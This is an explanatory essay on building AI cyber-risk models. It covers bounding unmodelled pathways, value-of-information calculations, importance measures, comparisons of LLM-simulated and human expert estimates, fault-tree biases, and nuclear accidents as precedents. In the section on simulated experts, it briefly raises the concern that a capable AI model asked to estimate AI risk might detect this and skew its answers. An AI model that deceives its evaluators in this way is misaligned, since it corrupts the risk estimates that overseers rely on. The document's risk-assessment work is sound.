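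An AI analyst could begin with an equally pessimistic first tier by assuming that every step AI could help with succeeds. Suppose that pathway E requires an employee inside the target company to plug in a device, and that at most five groups would each try this twice a year. Experts are confident that no more than 5% of attempts would find a willing employee, and a successful attack could cost at most $20 million. With the probability of every other step set to 100%, the upper bound is 5 × 2 × 0.05 × $20 million = $10 million a year, which the analyst can calculate without knowing anything about the model's hacking skills.

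This works only if AI leaves some part of the calculation unchanged. AI might also help criminals find and persuade a willing employee, or increase the number of groups from five to 50. With 50 groups, the bound would rise to $100 million, and E would no longer be negligible.

### Why the bounds are hard to defend for AI

A long record without an event can support an upper bound on the event's rate. If something hasn't happened in T years and its rate is constant, an analyst can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T per year. Astronomers have watched the sun for 400 years without seeing sunspots large enough to power a flare well beyond those on record. From this, Fiely and colleagues estimate the rate of such flares as 0.5/400 per year, or one in 800 years. That is an average estimate, and the 95% upper bound would be six times as high, or about one in 133 years.

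Murray and colleagues similarly note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk. But that bound may be too high to help. Thirty years without a type of attack would put its rate below 0.1 a year. If one attack would cost $50 billion, the expected loss could still be $5 billion a year, more than the upper bounds on all six pathways in the example combined. The record also comes mostly from years when attackers had no capable AI. If only the last two years count, the upper bound on the rate is 1.5 attacks a year, which is too high to rule out much.

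AI systems improve within months, so a bound that depends on what current models can't do may fail with the next release. A bound based on something that changes more slowly, such as the number of vulnerable power stations or the amount of money in an account, should last longer.

Attackers may also use routes missing from the model, which SaferAI's models ignore by setting the leak probability to zero. Suppose attackers have a 3% chance of succeeding through the routes in a model and a 2% chance through the missing ones. If the two are independent, the true chance of success is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or about 4.9%, so the model underestimates it by almost 40%. A leak probability of zero may be reasonable for a best guess, but an upper bound on the pathway's risk has to include the highest plausible leak probability.

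Dependence between the steps of a single attack is also easy to overlook. Multiplying the chances of steps, unlike adding up pathways, usually requires assuming independence, unless each figure already takes the earlier steps into account. Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models are built on the assumption that their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from detection.

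Suppose experts think that AI has a 10% chance of being able to do each of four steps, taken separately. If these chances are independent, the chance that it can do all four is one in 10,000. If an AI that can do one step can also do the others, the chance is close to 10%, a thousand times as high. When nobody knows how the steps are related, the only safe upper bound is the chance of the least likely step, which here is 10%. Modelling the relations directly would be better but takes more work, because a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs to consider.

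Some current arguments for leaving pathways out don't use bounds. Murray and colleagues think their preference for familiar attacks may be justified over the next 12 months, because new attacks, such as an AI agent spreading a worm through self-driving cars, are probably a fairly small part of the total risk. That may well be right for a typical year, but they give no figure. Even a very rough upper bound on the risk from new attacks would let readers see how much the conclusion depends on that judgment.

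### What a lower bound can and can't show

If analysts model only some pathways and have no upper bound on the rest, their total will tend to be too low. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on AI risk. They add that nobody has objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, and harder to judge for loss of control, which has no close historical parallel.

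A partial total is a true lower bound only if the figures in it aren't too high. If SaferAI's simulated experts overestimated the damage from invoice fraud, for example, the excess could be larger than the damage from some of the missing pathways. An analyst who wants a lower bound should add up the low ends of the estimates rather than the best guesses.

A lower bound can show that a risk is over a limit but not that it is under one. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of $2,200 million a year for the six pathways in the example, and full models narrow the combined loss from A, B and C to between $900 million and $1,950 million. The other three add at most $80 million, so the total is at most $2,030 million, and the developer has shown that the listed risk is under the limit. Without the cheap study of F, the total could be as high as $2,500 million, and the developer couldn't show that it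 met the limit, even with equally good models of A, B and C. If the low end for A, B and C had been $2,300 million, the regulator could conclude that the risk was too high without looking at the other three.

Murray and colleagues want models to support claims such as 90% confidence that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. A partial model can support that claim, but not the claim that damage will stay below $1 billion. To check a risk against a limit, they propose working out how each modelled scenario relates to the wider group it represents, then scaling the limit down to match. If a ransomware scenario stands for a tenth of all ransomware losses, it gets a tenth of the limit. The result depends heavily on that fraction. If the true fraction is a twentieth, the scenario could meet its share of the limit while total ransomware losses were twice the limit.

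*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) judges AI risk estimates too unreliable for companies to base decisions on them alone. It recommends relying mainly on limits for what a model can do, and using risk limits to help set those. It also warns that a risk limit could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Leaving out an awkward pathway is probably the easiest way to lower an estimate, and is much harder to notice than a false number. Requiring either a model or a published upper bound for every listed pathway would make such omissions more difficult.

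Lower bounds are more useful for comparing interventions. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of total damage and still rank the same safeguard first. But the unquantified pathways can still affect that ranking. Suppose safeguard X would cut the losses from A, B and C by $300 million a year, and safeguard Y by $200 million. If the other pathways cost at most $80 million, Y can't save more than $280 million, so X is better, provided that X doesn't drive attackers towards those other pathways. If they could cost $550 million, Y might save up to $750 million, so either safeguard could be better.

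### When losses arrive together

An upper bound on expected loss doesn't limit the loss in a single year. Pathway F's original bound of $500 million a year could represent a steady loss or a 1% chance each year of losing $50 billion. When several pathways are left unquantified, the chance of an extreme total loss also depends on whether they tend to cause losses at the same time.

Suppose an analyst leaves out ten pathways, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 billion loss. Their combined expected loss is $100 million a year, whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, the chance that three or more cause losses in the same year, totaling at least $3 billion, is about one in 8,800.

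Now suppose the ten attacks share a cause. Each year there is a 5% chance that someone publishes a trick that disables the safeguards on every major AI model. In those years each attack has a 20% chance of happening, and in other years none happens. Each attack still has a 1% chance per year, and the expected loss is still $100 million. But the chance of losing at least $3 billion in a year is now about one in 62, roughly 140 times as high.

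Shared causes like this are quite plausible, because many pathways depend on the same few AI models. An analyst should look for common causes among the pathways not chosen for full modelling. If several of them depend on the same safeguard, it may be worth modelling that safeguard's failure as a separate pathway, even though each of the original pathways is small.

Several of the upper bounds can also be wrong for the same reason. If an analyst leaves out 30 pathways because experts believe AI can't yet plan a long attack without human help, and the experts are wrong, all 30 bounds could be too low. Recording the main assumption behind each bound makes it easy to find the bounds that share one.

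An analyst can calculate an upper limit on the chance of a very bad year without knowing how the pathways' losses depend on each other. By Markov's inequality, the chance of losing at least a given amount is at most the expected loss divided by that amount. If the pathways outside the models have an expected loss of at most $80 million a year, the chance that they cost $10 billion or more in a year is at most 0.8%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the analyst would have to reduce the $80 million to $10 million, or find evidence that the losses are unlikely to occur together.

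## How should analyst time be divided among the pathways that remain?

Even after screening, the remaining pathways usually need more expert time than the analyst has. The analyst could spend the available time on the pathway with the largest expected loss, the one whose loss is most uncertain, or the one where an answer is most likely to change a decision, and these are often different pathways.

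In 1966, the decision theorist Ronald Howard showed how to calculate the value of information, which gives analysts a way to choose which pathways to study. A study's value is the expected loss from the best decision made without it, minus the expected loss from the best decision made with it. If no result could change what anyone does, the study has no value, however large the risk.

### What a study is worth

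Suppose experts think that pathway X costs an average of either $20 million or $200 million a year, with equal chance, and that a study could show which. A safeguard costing $60 million a year would halve the loss. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Without a study, the expected loss is $110 million. A $60 million safeguard would cut that to $55 million but bring the total cost to $115 million, so the company should not buy it. If the company knew the loss in advance, it would skip the safeguard for a $20 million loss and buy it for a $200 million loss, paying $60 million plus the remaining $100 million, or $160 million in all. The average of $20 million and $160 million is $90 million, which is $20 million less than the expected loss without a study, so a study is worth at most $20 million.

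Pathway Y costs either $600 million or $1,000 million. The same safeguard would reduce the total cost to $360 million or $560 million, so it is worth buying in either case. A study of this choice has no value because it could not change the decision, even though Y's expected loss is seven times as large as X's.

The safeguard pays for itself whenever the loss is above $120 million. Of the two pathways, only X has a range that includes that figure. An analyst who has rough ranges from the screening stage can check this in minutes, before asking any expert for a detailed estimate.

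Uncertainty is a poor guide partly because it depends on how the analyst measures it. Y is more uncertain if the measure is the difference between the two figures, which is $400 million for Y and $180 million for X. X is more uncertain if the measure is their ratio, because its figures differ tenfold and Y's differ by less than a factor of two.

The chance of changing a decision isn't quite the right target either. Pathway Z has a 99% chance of costing $10 million a year and a 1% chance of costing $10 billion:

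| Pathway | Possible loss ($ million a year) | Expected loss | Chance that a perfect study changes the decision | Average saving if it does | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 or 200 | 110 | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| Y | 600 or 1,000 | 800 | 0% | – | 0 |
| Z | 10 or 10,000 | 110 | 1% | 4,940 | 49 |

A study of Z would almost certainly leave the decision unchanged. It is still worth more than twice as much as a study of X, because the company would save so much in the rare case where the study found a bad result. The analyst should therefore value each study by multiplying the chance that it changes the decision by the amount the change would save.

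Real studies are sometimes wrong. If a study of X is right 80% of the time, its value falls from $20 million to $11 million. If it is right less than about 56% of the time, it is worth nothing, because even a "high" result wouldn't raise the expected loss above $120 million.

Even $11 million is over a thousand times what SaferAI's human panel cost. Expert time is scarcer than money, so the analyst should compare the pathways by value per week of panel time. If the panel needed two weeks for X and ten for Z, X would yield $10 million a week and Z about $5 million, so the analyst should quantify X first.

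These values depend on which decisions the analyst considers. Suppose a second safeguard for Y would remove the rest of the loss for another $400 million. With the first safeguard in place, the remaining loss is either $300 million or $500 million, so the second is worth buying only in the worse case. Without a study, the company expects to pay $400 million whether it buys the second safeguard or not. If it knew the remaining loss, it would pay $300 million or $400 million, an average of $350 million. A study of Y is now worth $50 million, more than a study of either X or Z.

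Or suppose that buying the first safeguard once protects against both X and Y. The company should then buy it because of Y alone, so studying X loses its value. This could easily happen in AI, where one restriction on a model may affect dozens of pathways. Listing the safeguards under consideration, and the pathways each would affect, may therefore save more expert time than refining the ranking of the pathways.

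The method also requires analysts to estimate probabilities before the study that is meant to improve them. An analyst who wrongly rules out a low loss for Y will put the study's value at zero. That mistake would cost the company at most $60 million, the price of an unnecessary safeguard. Wrongly ruling out a very high loss, as an analyst might for Z, would cost far more.

### Choosing steps within a scenario

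The same problem comes up again inside each scenario, because experts can estimate only some of a full model's parameters carefully. Reactor engineers choose with importance measures, which show how much the total risk depends on each event. The best known is Fussell-Vesely importance, the share of the risk that would disappear if an event never happened:

FVᵢ = (R − Rᵢ₌₀) ÷ R

R is the total risk, and Rᵢ₌₀ is the risk with the probability of event i set to zero. The NRC found that removing the loss of outside power would cut core damage at Surry by 61%, so that event has an importance of 0.61.

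Engineers often also calculate the opposite, called risk achievement worth, which is the number of times larger the risk would be if the event were certain. The office assistant that leaks customer records shows how much the two measures can differ:

| Event | Probability | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: criminal plants a document | 0.1 | 33% | 4 |
| B: criminal hijacks an account | 0.02 | 66% | 34 |
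| C: assistant obeys | 0.5 | 100% | 2 |
| D: mail filter misses the records | 0.2 | 100% | 5 |
| E: employee approves without checking | 0.1 | 33% | 4 |

C and D tie for first place on Fussell-Vesely importance because every route to a leak needs both. B is far ahead on risk achievement worth. Hijacked accounts are rare now, but if they became common, the criminal could give the instruction and approve the message without anyone else being careless.

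Fussell-Vesely importance measures the share of total risk that would disappear if a step could never succeed. It is of little use for choosing steps in SaferAI's cyber models, because attackers must complete every tactic in the chain and so every tactic scores 100%. Risk achievement worth, which measures how much the total would rise if a step were certain to succeed, suits AI better because uplift usually means making a step easier. If a step in the chain succeeds with probability p, perfect help from AI can multiply the total risk by at most 1/p.

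That is why Murray and colleagues could leave out steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. Even if AI made such a step certain, the total would rise by no more than 18% (1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18), which is small next to the uncertainty in the other factors. But these increases multiply, so with four omitted steps, AI could nearly double the chance of success without changing the model's estimate. An analyst can guard against this by multiplying the limits for all the omitted steps and reporting the result.

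Analysts can also choose pathways by the resources attackers would need. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10% of the resources an attack needs. They picked 13 very damaging or potentially very damaging attacks since 2010, including NotPetya and the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat them.

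Each expert studied two attacks and estimated the working days and money that each phase would require. To keep the answers comparable, they all imagined a Google security expert of median skill working without AI. A second expert then reviewed or commented on each estimate. The researchers converted the days into dollars at $500,000 a year and calculated each phase's share:

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
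|---|---|---|
| Building the malicious software or other tools | 9 | 36% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19% |
| Achieving the final aim, such as copying data | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the hijacked machines remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Installing the software | 2 | 3% |

The averages rest on few attacks, and including SolarWinds raises the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000. The 10% rule also depends on how finely the analyst divides an attack. If effort were spread evenly, all seven phases used here would be bottlenecks at 14% each, but none of the 14 tactics in MITRE's catalogue would be, at 7% each.

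In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues prefer to look for bottlenecks in the likelihood of each step, which they think may apply more widely than cost. The two approaches can identify different bottlenecks. For example, delivering a fraudulent email costs almost nothing, but most attacks may fail at that step because recipients ignore the email.

Cost estimates can also reveal bottlenecks that an analyst would miss by looking only at the probability of success at each step. In some of its models, SaferAI assumes that attackers always succeed at researching the target and preparing their tools, and treats a failure there as an attack that never began. These are roughly the two most expensive phases in the Google estimates. If AI made them cheaper, the effect would appear as more attempts or more attackers, not as a higher chance of success.

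Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 hacking challenges to test the skills needed at the bottlenecks they had identified, and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, which solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and related skills, but about 6% on exploiting flaws, the focus of most earlier tests. Current models are far more capable, so these scores are out of date. They still show why analysts should decide which steps to measure before choosing tests, because a panel with only exploitation scores would have had no evidence about the skills this model was best at.

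### Where attackers fail and where AI helps them

Once a model has numbers, the analyst can calculate where attackers are most likely to fail. SaferAI does this with surprisal, a measure of how unexpected an event is. The surprisal of a step with success probability p is −log p, so a certain step has none and a very unlikely one has a lot. The logarithms of the steps add up to the logarithm of the whole attack's probability, P, which gives each step a share:

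share of step t = log pₜ ÷ log P

The invented ransomware attack from earlier, which succeeds 2% of the time, divides up like this:

| Step | Chance of success | Share of surprisal | Most that AI could multiply the total by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 0.4 | 23% | 2.5 |
| Gain administrator rights | 0.5 | 18% | 2 |
| Reach the valuable machines | 0.5 | 18% | 2 |
| Copy and encrypt the data | 0.2 | 41% | 5 |

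In SaferAI's ransomware model for smaller companies, the ranking of bottlenecks changed as AI improved. Without AI, attackers had more trouble gaining administrator rights than moving between machines, but the best AI of late 2025 reversed that order. Breaking in was the second-largest bottleneck in both cases, but it became relatively less important for an AI that could solve every task in the two tests used in the model.

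Surprisal shows where attackers still fail, but not how much AI has contributed. SaferAI measures that contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. When several factors rise together, each one's contribution depends on the order in which the analyst adds them. In the ransomware table at the start, the number of criminal groups rises by a quarter. That change adds $0.5 million to the $2 million baseline if it comes first, but about $1.3 million if it comes last, because the other factors have already risen. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order.

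Murray and colleagues apply the method to the logarithm of the total risk. Because the model multiplies its factors, the order makes no difference on this scale, and each factor contributes the logarithm of its ratio. In the invented example, the ratios are 1.25 for groups, 1.6 for attempts, 1.5 for the chance of success and 1.1 for harm. Attempts account for 39% of the increase, success for 34%, groups for 19% and harm for 8%.

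In the nine real models, no factor was consistently the main driver. A factor that explained most of the change in one scenario could have almost no effect in another, or could lower the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver, and the reasons the simulated experts gave included the greater risk of attracting the police and a shortage of infrastructure.

The researchers also divided the change in the chance of success among the steps. Five of MITRE's 14 tactics stood out: getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, moving between machines, and the final act of damage. These results also varied by scenario. Getting in was among the most important steps in many scenarios, but its share was negative in others.

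In the ransomware model that human experts estimated, most of the improvement in the chance of success with late-2025 AI came from gaining administrator rights, and little came from moving between machines. This fits the change in bottlenecks, since AI had made one obstacle easier and left the next one as the bigger problem. For the more capable AI, the contributions were more even.

No single factor drove uplift in every scenario, so analysts can't safely study just one factor in each new scenario and guess the rest. No factor stood out as a source of uncertainty either, since all four contributed about equally when the researchers measured how far knowing each one would change the distribution of total risk.

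SaferAI scales the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100% in every scenario. A factor can therefore have a 60% share even when risk barely changes, and a scenario in which risk doubles can look the same as one in which it rises by 2%. Some negative shares probably come from the simulated experts' narrow ranges, which can lower an average even when the best guess rises.

An analyst also can't calculate either measure until the model has numbers, by which time the experts have done most of their work. The analyst can get around this by first filling in the whole model with quick guesses, varying each guess across its plausible range, and asking experts only about those that change the result. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in an expert workshop favoured similar checks. If the total barely changes when a parameter varies widely, an error in that parameter may matter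 less. If the factors keep the same ranking when different people supply the estimates, the model is at least internally coherent, though it could still be wrong.

### Which estimates need human experts?

SaferAI assigned nine human experts to the scenario of ransomware against smaller companies and five simulated experts, all run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to the other eight scenarios. The simulated experts gave only one round of estimates because a second round had made little difference in early trials. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible figures.

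On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Three of the four main factors are quantities, so these gaps multiply. If the simulated experts' estimates of attackers, attempts and harm were each half the human ones, their total would be an eighth as large.

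The human experts weren't necessarily right. They disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the AI in the question became more capable. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The simulated experts made a different mistake, sometimes predicting less uplift from a more capable AI than from a weaker one.

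Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware exercise with two other models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz was also a co-author of the cyber study.) They created five simulated experts with each model and had them answer twice, with a summary of the group's views in between. The probabilities again came close to the human ones, and the counts again did not. These are the median answers for the most capable AI in the exercise:

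| Quantity | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts (the two medians multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The simulated experts in SaferAI's study gave low quantities, but Claude Opus 4.1 gave very high ones, so analysts can't fix the problem by scaling up every simulated estimate. The models' written reasons didn't explain the gap, because they included the same limits on the growth of crime, such as policing, but led to very different numbers.

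The researchers did trace another disagreement to the wording of a question. The ransomware worksheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two and started from $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of the human starting point. The median for GPT-5.1's panel then stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI, but the median for Claude Opus 4.1's panel rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level.

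Discussion had made this error worse. One simulated expert on the Claude panel had read the original question correctly and answered $575,000, but cut its answer to $275,000 after seeing that the others were much lower. Human panels can fail in the same way, so an analyst should check an outlier's reasons before treating convergence as progress.

Lorenz and Fritz also tested the method on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's score on a hacking test, showed the simulated experts the other agents' scores, and asked them to estimate the missing one. The two models' estimates were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points when the average of the other scores was used as the estimate. The experts' ranges were too narrow, though, and contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

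This is good evidence that language models can estimate probabilities and rates from a well-prepared briefing, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate how many criminals will take up a new tool, which no hacking test measures. The panels disagree most on the estimates that have not yet been tested against known answers.

A bias in one direction can also distort the choice between pathways. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five language models with experienced security professionals on 18 questions about risk. The professionals mostly gave medium-to-high ratings, while the models typically gave lower ones. If humans estimate one pathway and language models estimate another, the first may rank higher only because humans estimated it. To compare pathways, an analyst should therefore have the same simulated panel estimate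 all of them, including those that humans have already estimated.

Jackson and colleagues raise the broader concern that the simulated estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks the analyst is trying to measure. A more capable model might detect this and skew its answers. Policymakers may also trust human judgment more, even when the simulated estimates are just as accurate.

However, the low cost is a strong argument for getting rough estimates for every pathway that survives screening. The repeat of the ransomware exercise took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. It makes sense to use several AI models, because changing the model altered the answers about twice as much as changing the expert's profile, and discussion did little to close the gap between models.

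Human time could then go to the estimates that simulated experts handle worst. Four of the ten factors in the ransomware model are quantities: the number of attackers, their attempts, the ransom and the cost of recovery. If human experts estimated only those, each would make 20 estimates per round instead of 50, and the same panel could cover two scenarios in less time than one would otherwise take.

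### Should analysts ask for the total directly?

When SaferAI presented its models online, one critic questioned whether analysts should break the risk into factors. The critic suggested instead showing cybersecurity experts everything known about an AI model and asking how much annual damage they expect from it.

The critic was mainly concerned about what a fixed chain of steps leaves out. As losses mount, defenders may spend more and governments may intervene. Far more groups may try an attack that proves very profitable, and attackers may run out of easy targets. Omitting one of these effects could add more error to the total than better estimates of the individual steps would remove. Experts who are asked to estimate the total can allow for all of them.

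Jakub Krys, a SaferAI researcher, agreed that the fixed structure is probably the models' biggest drawback. But he wasn't confident that direct estimates would handle these effects any better. When an expert gives only a single number for next year's damage, readers can't tell whether the expert considered how defenders would react.

The two sides also disagreed about whether expert agreement is a good reason to prefer narrow questions. SaferAI had found agreement easier to reach on such questions. The critic argued that experts who agree on every narrow question but not on the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and that the organisers' choice of model hides this disagreement. Krys replied that experts asked for a total may be picturing different attacks, so some of their apparent disagreement is only about what the question means. Narrow questions make such misunderstandings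 easier to separate from real differences of opinion.

The ransom question supports him on this point. Its two readings produced estimates that differed by more than a factor of three, and the researchers could find the cause because the ransom was a separate estimate with its own reasons. The same confusion would have been much harder to spot in a single figure for annual damage. But finding a disagreement doesn't make the total accurate, and a model with clearly defined parts can still omit the most important one.

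Whether breaking down the total improves accuracy depends largely on how the errors combine. Suppose a model multiplies ten factors, and experts are typically wrong by 30% on each. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.3. If they all go in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of about 14. Experts who overestimate AI's skill at one step probably overestimate it at others, so the actual error is probably between these two figures. A direct estimate would be better only if experts could estimate the total more accurately than that.

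SaferAI cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which people gave better estimates when they broke a question into parts, but acknowledged the results might not carry over to AI risk. The critic didn't compare the two methods either. Krys said the team would like to run both and use the direct estimates to check the detailed ones, but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

Direct questions can produce usable answers. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical levels of skill, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. A fivefold increase in so severe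 a risk justifies a closer look at the pathway. However, these estimates don't show whether AI would help most with designing, producing or releasing the pathogen, which someone choosing a safeguard would need to know.

The critic has made a good case that a detailed model can miss effects large enough to change its total. SaferAI has shown that such a model can help identify where the risk and the disagreements come from. Neither has shown which method gives the more accurate total. A direct estimate is probably enough to decide whether a pathway deserves further study, because the analyst only needs to know whether the plausible range crosses the point where a decision would change. To choose between a safeguard that makes break-ins harder and one that reduces the number of attackers, the analyst needs separate estimates of those factors.

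Combining the methods would add very little work. The team could have asked each of the nine ransomware experts to estimate the total annual damage before showing them any of the steps, then compared each answer with the product of that expert's estimates for the steps. If an expert expected $50 million in damage but gave factors that multiplied to $500 million, the team could ask why. The expert might have assumed that defenders would react, in which case the team would need to add a factor to the model, or might not have noticed how quickly the separate increases multiply.

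## Which harms does the selection miss, and when should it be redone?

Careful estimates can't help with a pathway that was left off the list. Experiments show that people who review a list underestimate how much it leaves out, and nuclear engineers have been surprised by hazards they had good reason to expect. AI analysts also have predictable blind spots, and their lists go out of date within months.

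### What people overlook when a list is incomplete

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people notice gaps in a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The researchers asked 93 students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and to divide them among the seven branches.

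Two smaller groups of students saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. If people had allowed for what was missing, the share they gave to "all other problems" would have grown by the share of the missing branches. It grew much less:

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been | What they answered |
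|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made about 41% of the adjustment they should have, compared with 16% for the students who saw the same shortened tree. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

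The groups were small, and the "right" answers in the table come from people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. But the researchers got the same result when they repeated the study. They also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought starting failures were less likely overall, so an incomplete list can lower the estimate of the total.

One possible explanation is that people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Another is that they aren't sure which branch a fault belongs to. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested both explanations against a third, that causes missing from the diagram don't come to mind. They concluded that this third effect is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that unclear categories make it worse.

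An AI analyst who asks experts how much risk lies outside the models could make the same mistake. Suppose the modelled pathways cost $100 million a year and experts say, as the mechanics did, that everything else makes up 21.5% of the total. The analyst would estimate a total of $127 million. If the true share is 44.1%, the total is $179 million, and the unmodelled harm is almost three times as large as the analyst thinks.

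A branch doesn't need much detail to get people's attention. Slovic and colleagues report that people could judge a branch about as well from its name alone as from a full list of the faults under it. Naming every known pathway, including those nobody plans to model, is therefore an easy way to reduce the bias.

How the analyst divides the list still matters. People attributed about 30% more failures to a set of problems when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. A list with nine kinds of cyber attack and a single entry for loss of control would probably lead experts to favour cyber attacks for this reason alone.

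### Why a detailed scenario seems more likely

Writing a scenario in detail can also distort the choice of pathways. Adding a step can never make a scenario more likely, because the longer version is only one of the ways the outcome could happen, but people often judge the longer version more likely.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Some students considered a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and others considered an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

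Professional forecasters made a larger error. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group gave a 0.47% chance, more than three times as high, that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be completely suspended. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred, then don't adjust enough for the chance that the cause won't occur.

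None of these people contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Experts on a screening panel also see only one version of each pathway. If one pathway is described with a specific attacker, a brand of firewall and six steps, and another in a single line about an AI system escaping control, the panel will probably rate the first too high relative to the second.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from one chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could happen in many ways, each unlikely. Loss of control may well be an outcome of the second kind. They still consider scenarios useful for prompting the imagination, showing that an outcome is possible and setting bounds on its probability.

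An analyst can limit the problem by asking experts how likely the broad outcome is before showing them the scenario. Suppose they think there is a 2% chance that a cyber attack will black out a city this year, and a 25% chance that such an attack would involve a firewall flaw. The firewall scenario then gets 0.5%, and adding detail cannot raise that figure. It also helps to describe every candidate scenario at about the same length until the screening is over.

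### Fire at Browns Ferry and the tsunami at Fukushima

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama held up a lit candle to check for air leaks around cables. The foam seal caught fire, and the fire damaged about 1,600 cables. It burned for nearly six and a half hours and disabled all the emergency core cooling systems on one reactor and most of those on another, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*. The water above the core fell from its normal depth of about 15 feet to an estimated 18 inches before workers refilled the reactor using pumps that weren't part of the safety systems.

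The reactor had five emergency cooling systems so that one could take over from another, but their control cables ran so close together that a single fire could disable all five. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Suppose each system fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 10 billion attempts. If there is also a one-in-100,000 chance of such a fire, the risk of losing all five is about 100,000 times as high.

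Fire was already a known hazard. Engineers had published standards for testing cables and keeping safety circuits independent, and government inspectors had recorded a concern about the electrical equipment before the fire. But the NRC says that the fire rules of the time relied heavily on design requirements for large non-nuclear industrial sites, and not on quantitative safety studies. The analysis had missed the pathway in which one fire defeated several safety systems at once.

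The final version of the *Reactor Safety Study*, published seven months after the Browns Ferry fire, put the chance of a meltdown from a similar fire at about 20% of the chance from all the other causes it had analysed. By 1990, the NRC estimated that core damage at Peach Bottom was over four times as likely to come from fires as from the plant's internal accidents, so a pathway that analysts had barely quantified had become one of the largest estimated risks.

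The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants* explains that the agency based its new fire rules on a set of imagined serious fires, before anyone had probabilistic studies of fire risk to work from. AI developers can likewise adopt a safeguard before they model the risk, if the safeguard is cheap and the possible harm is severe.

At Fukushima Daiichi, analysts had considered tsunamis from the beginning, but they were too slow to revise their estimates. When the government approved construction in 1966, the plant was designed for a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 metres, based on the height of a 1960 tsunami from Chile at a nearby port. In 2002 the owner, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres using a new method from Japan's civil engineering society.

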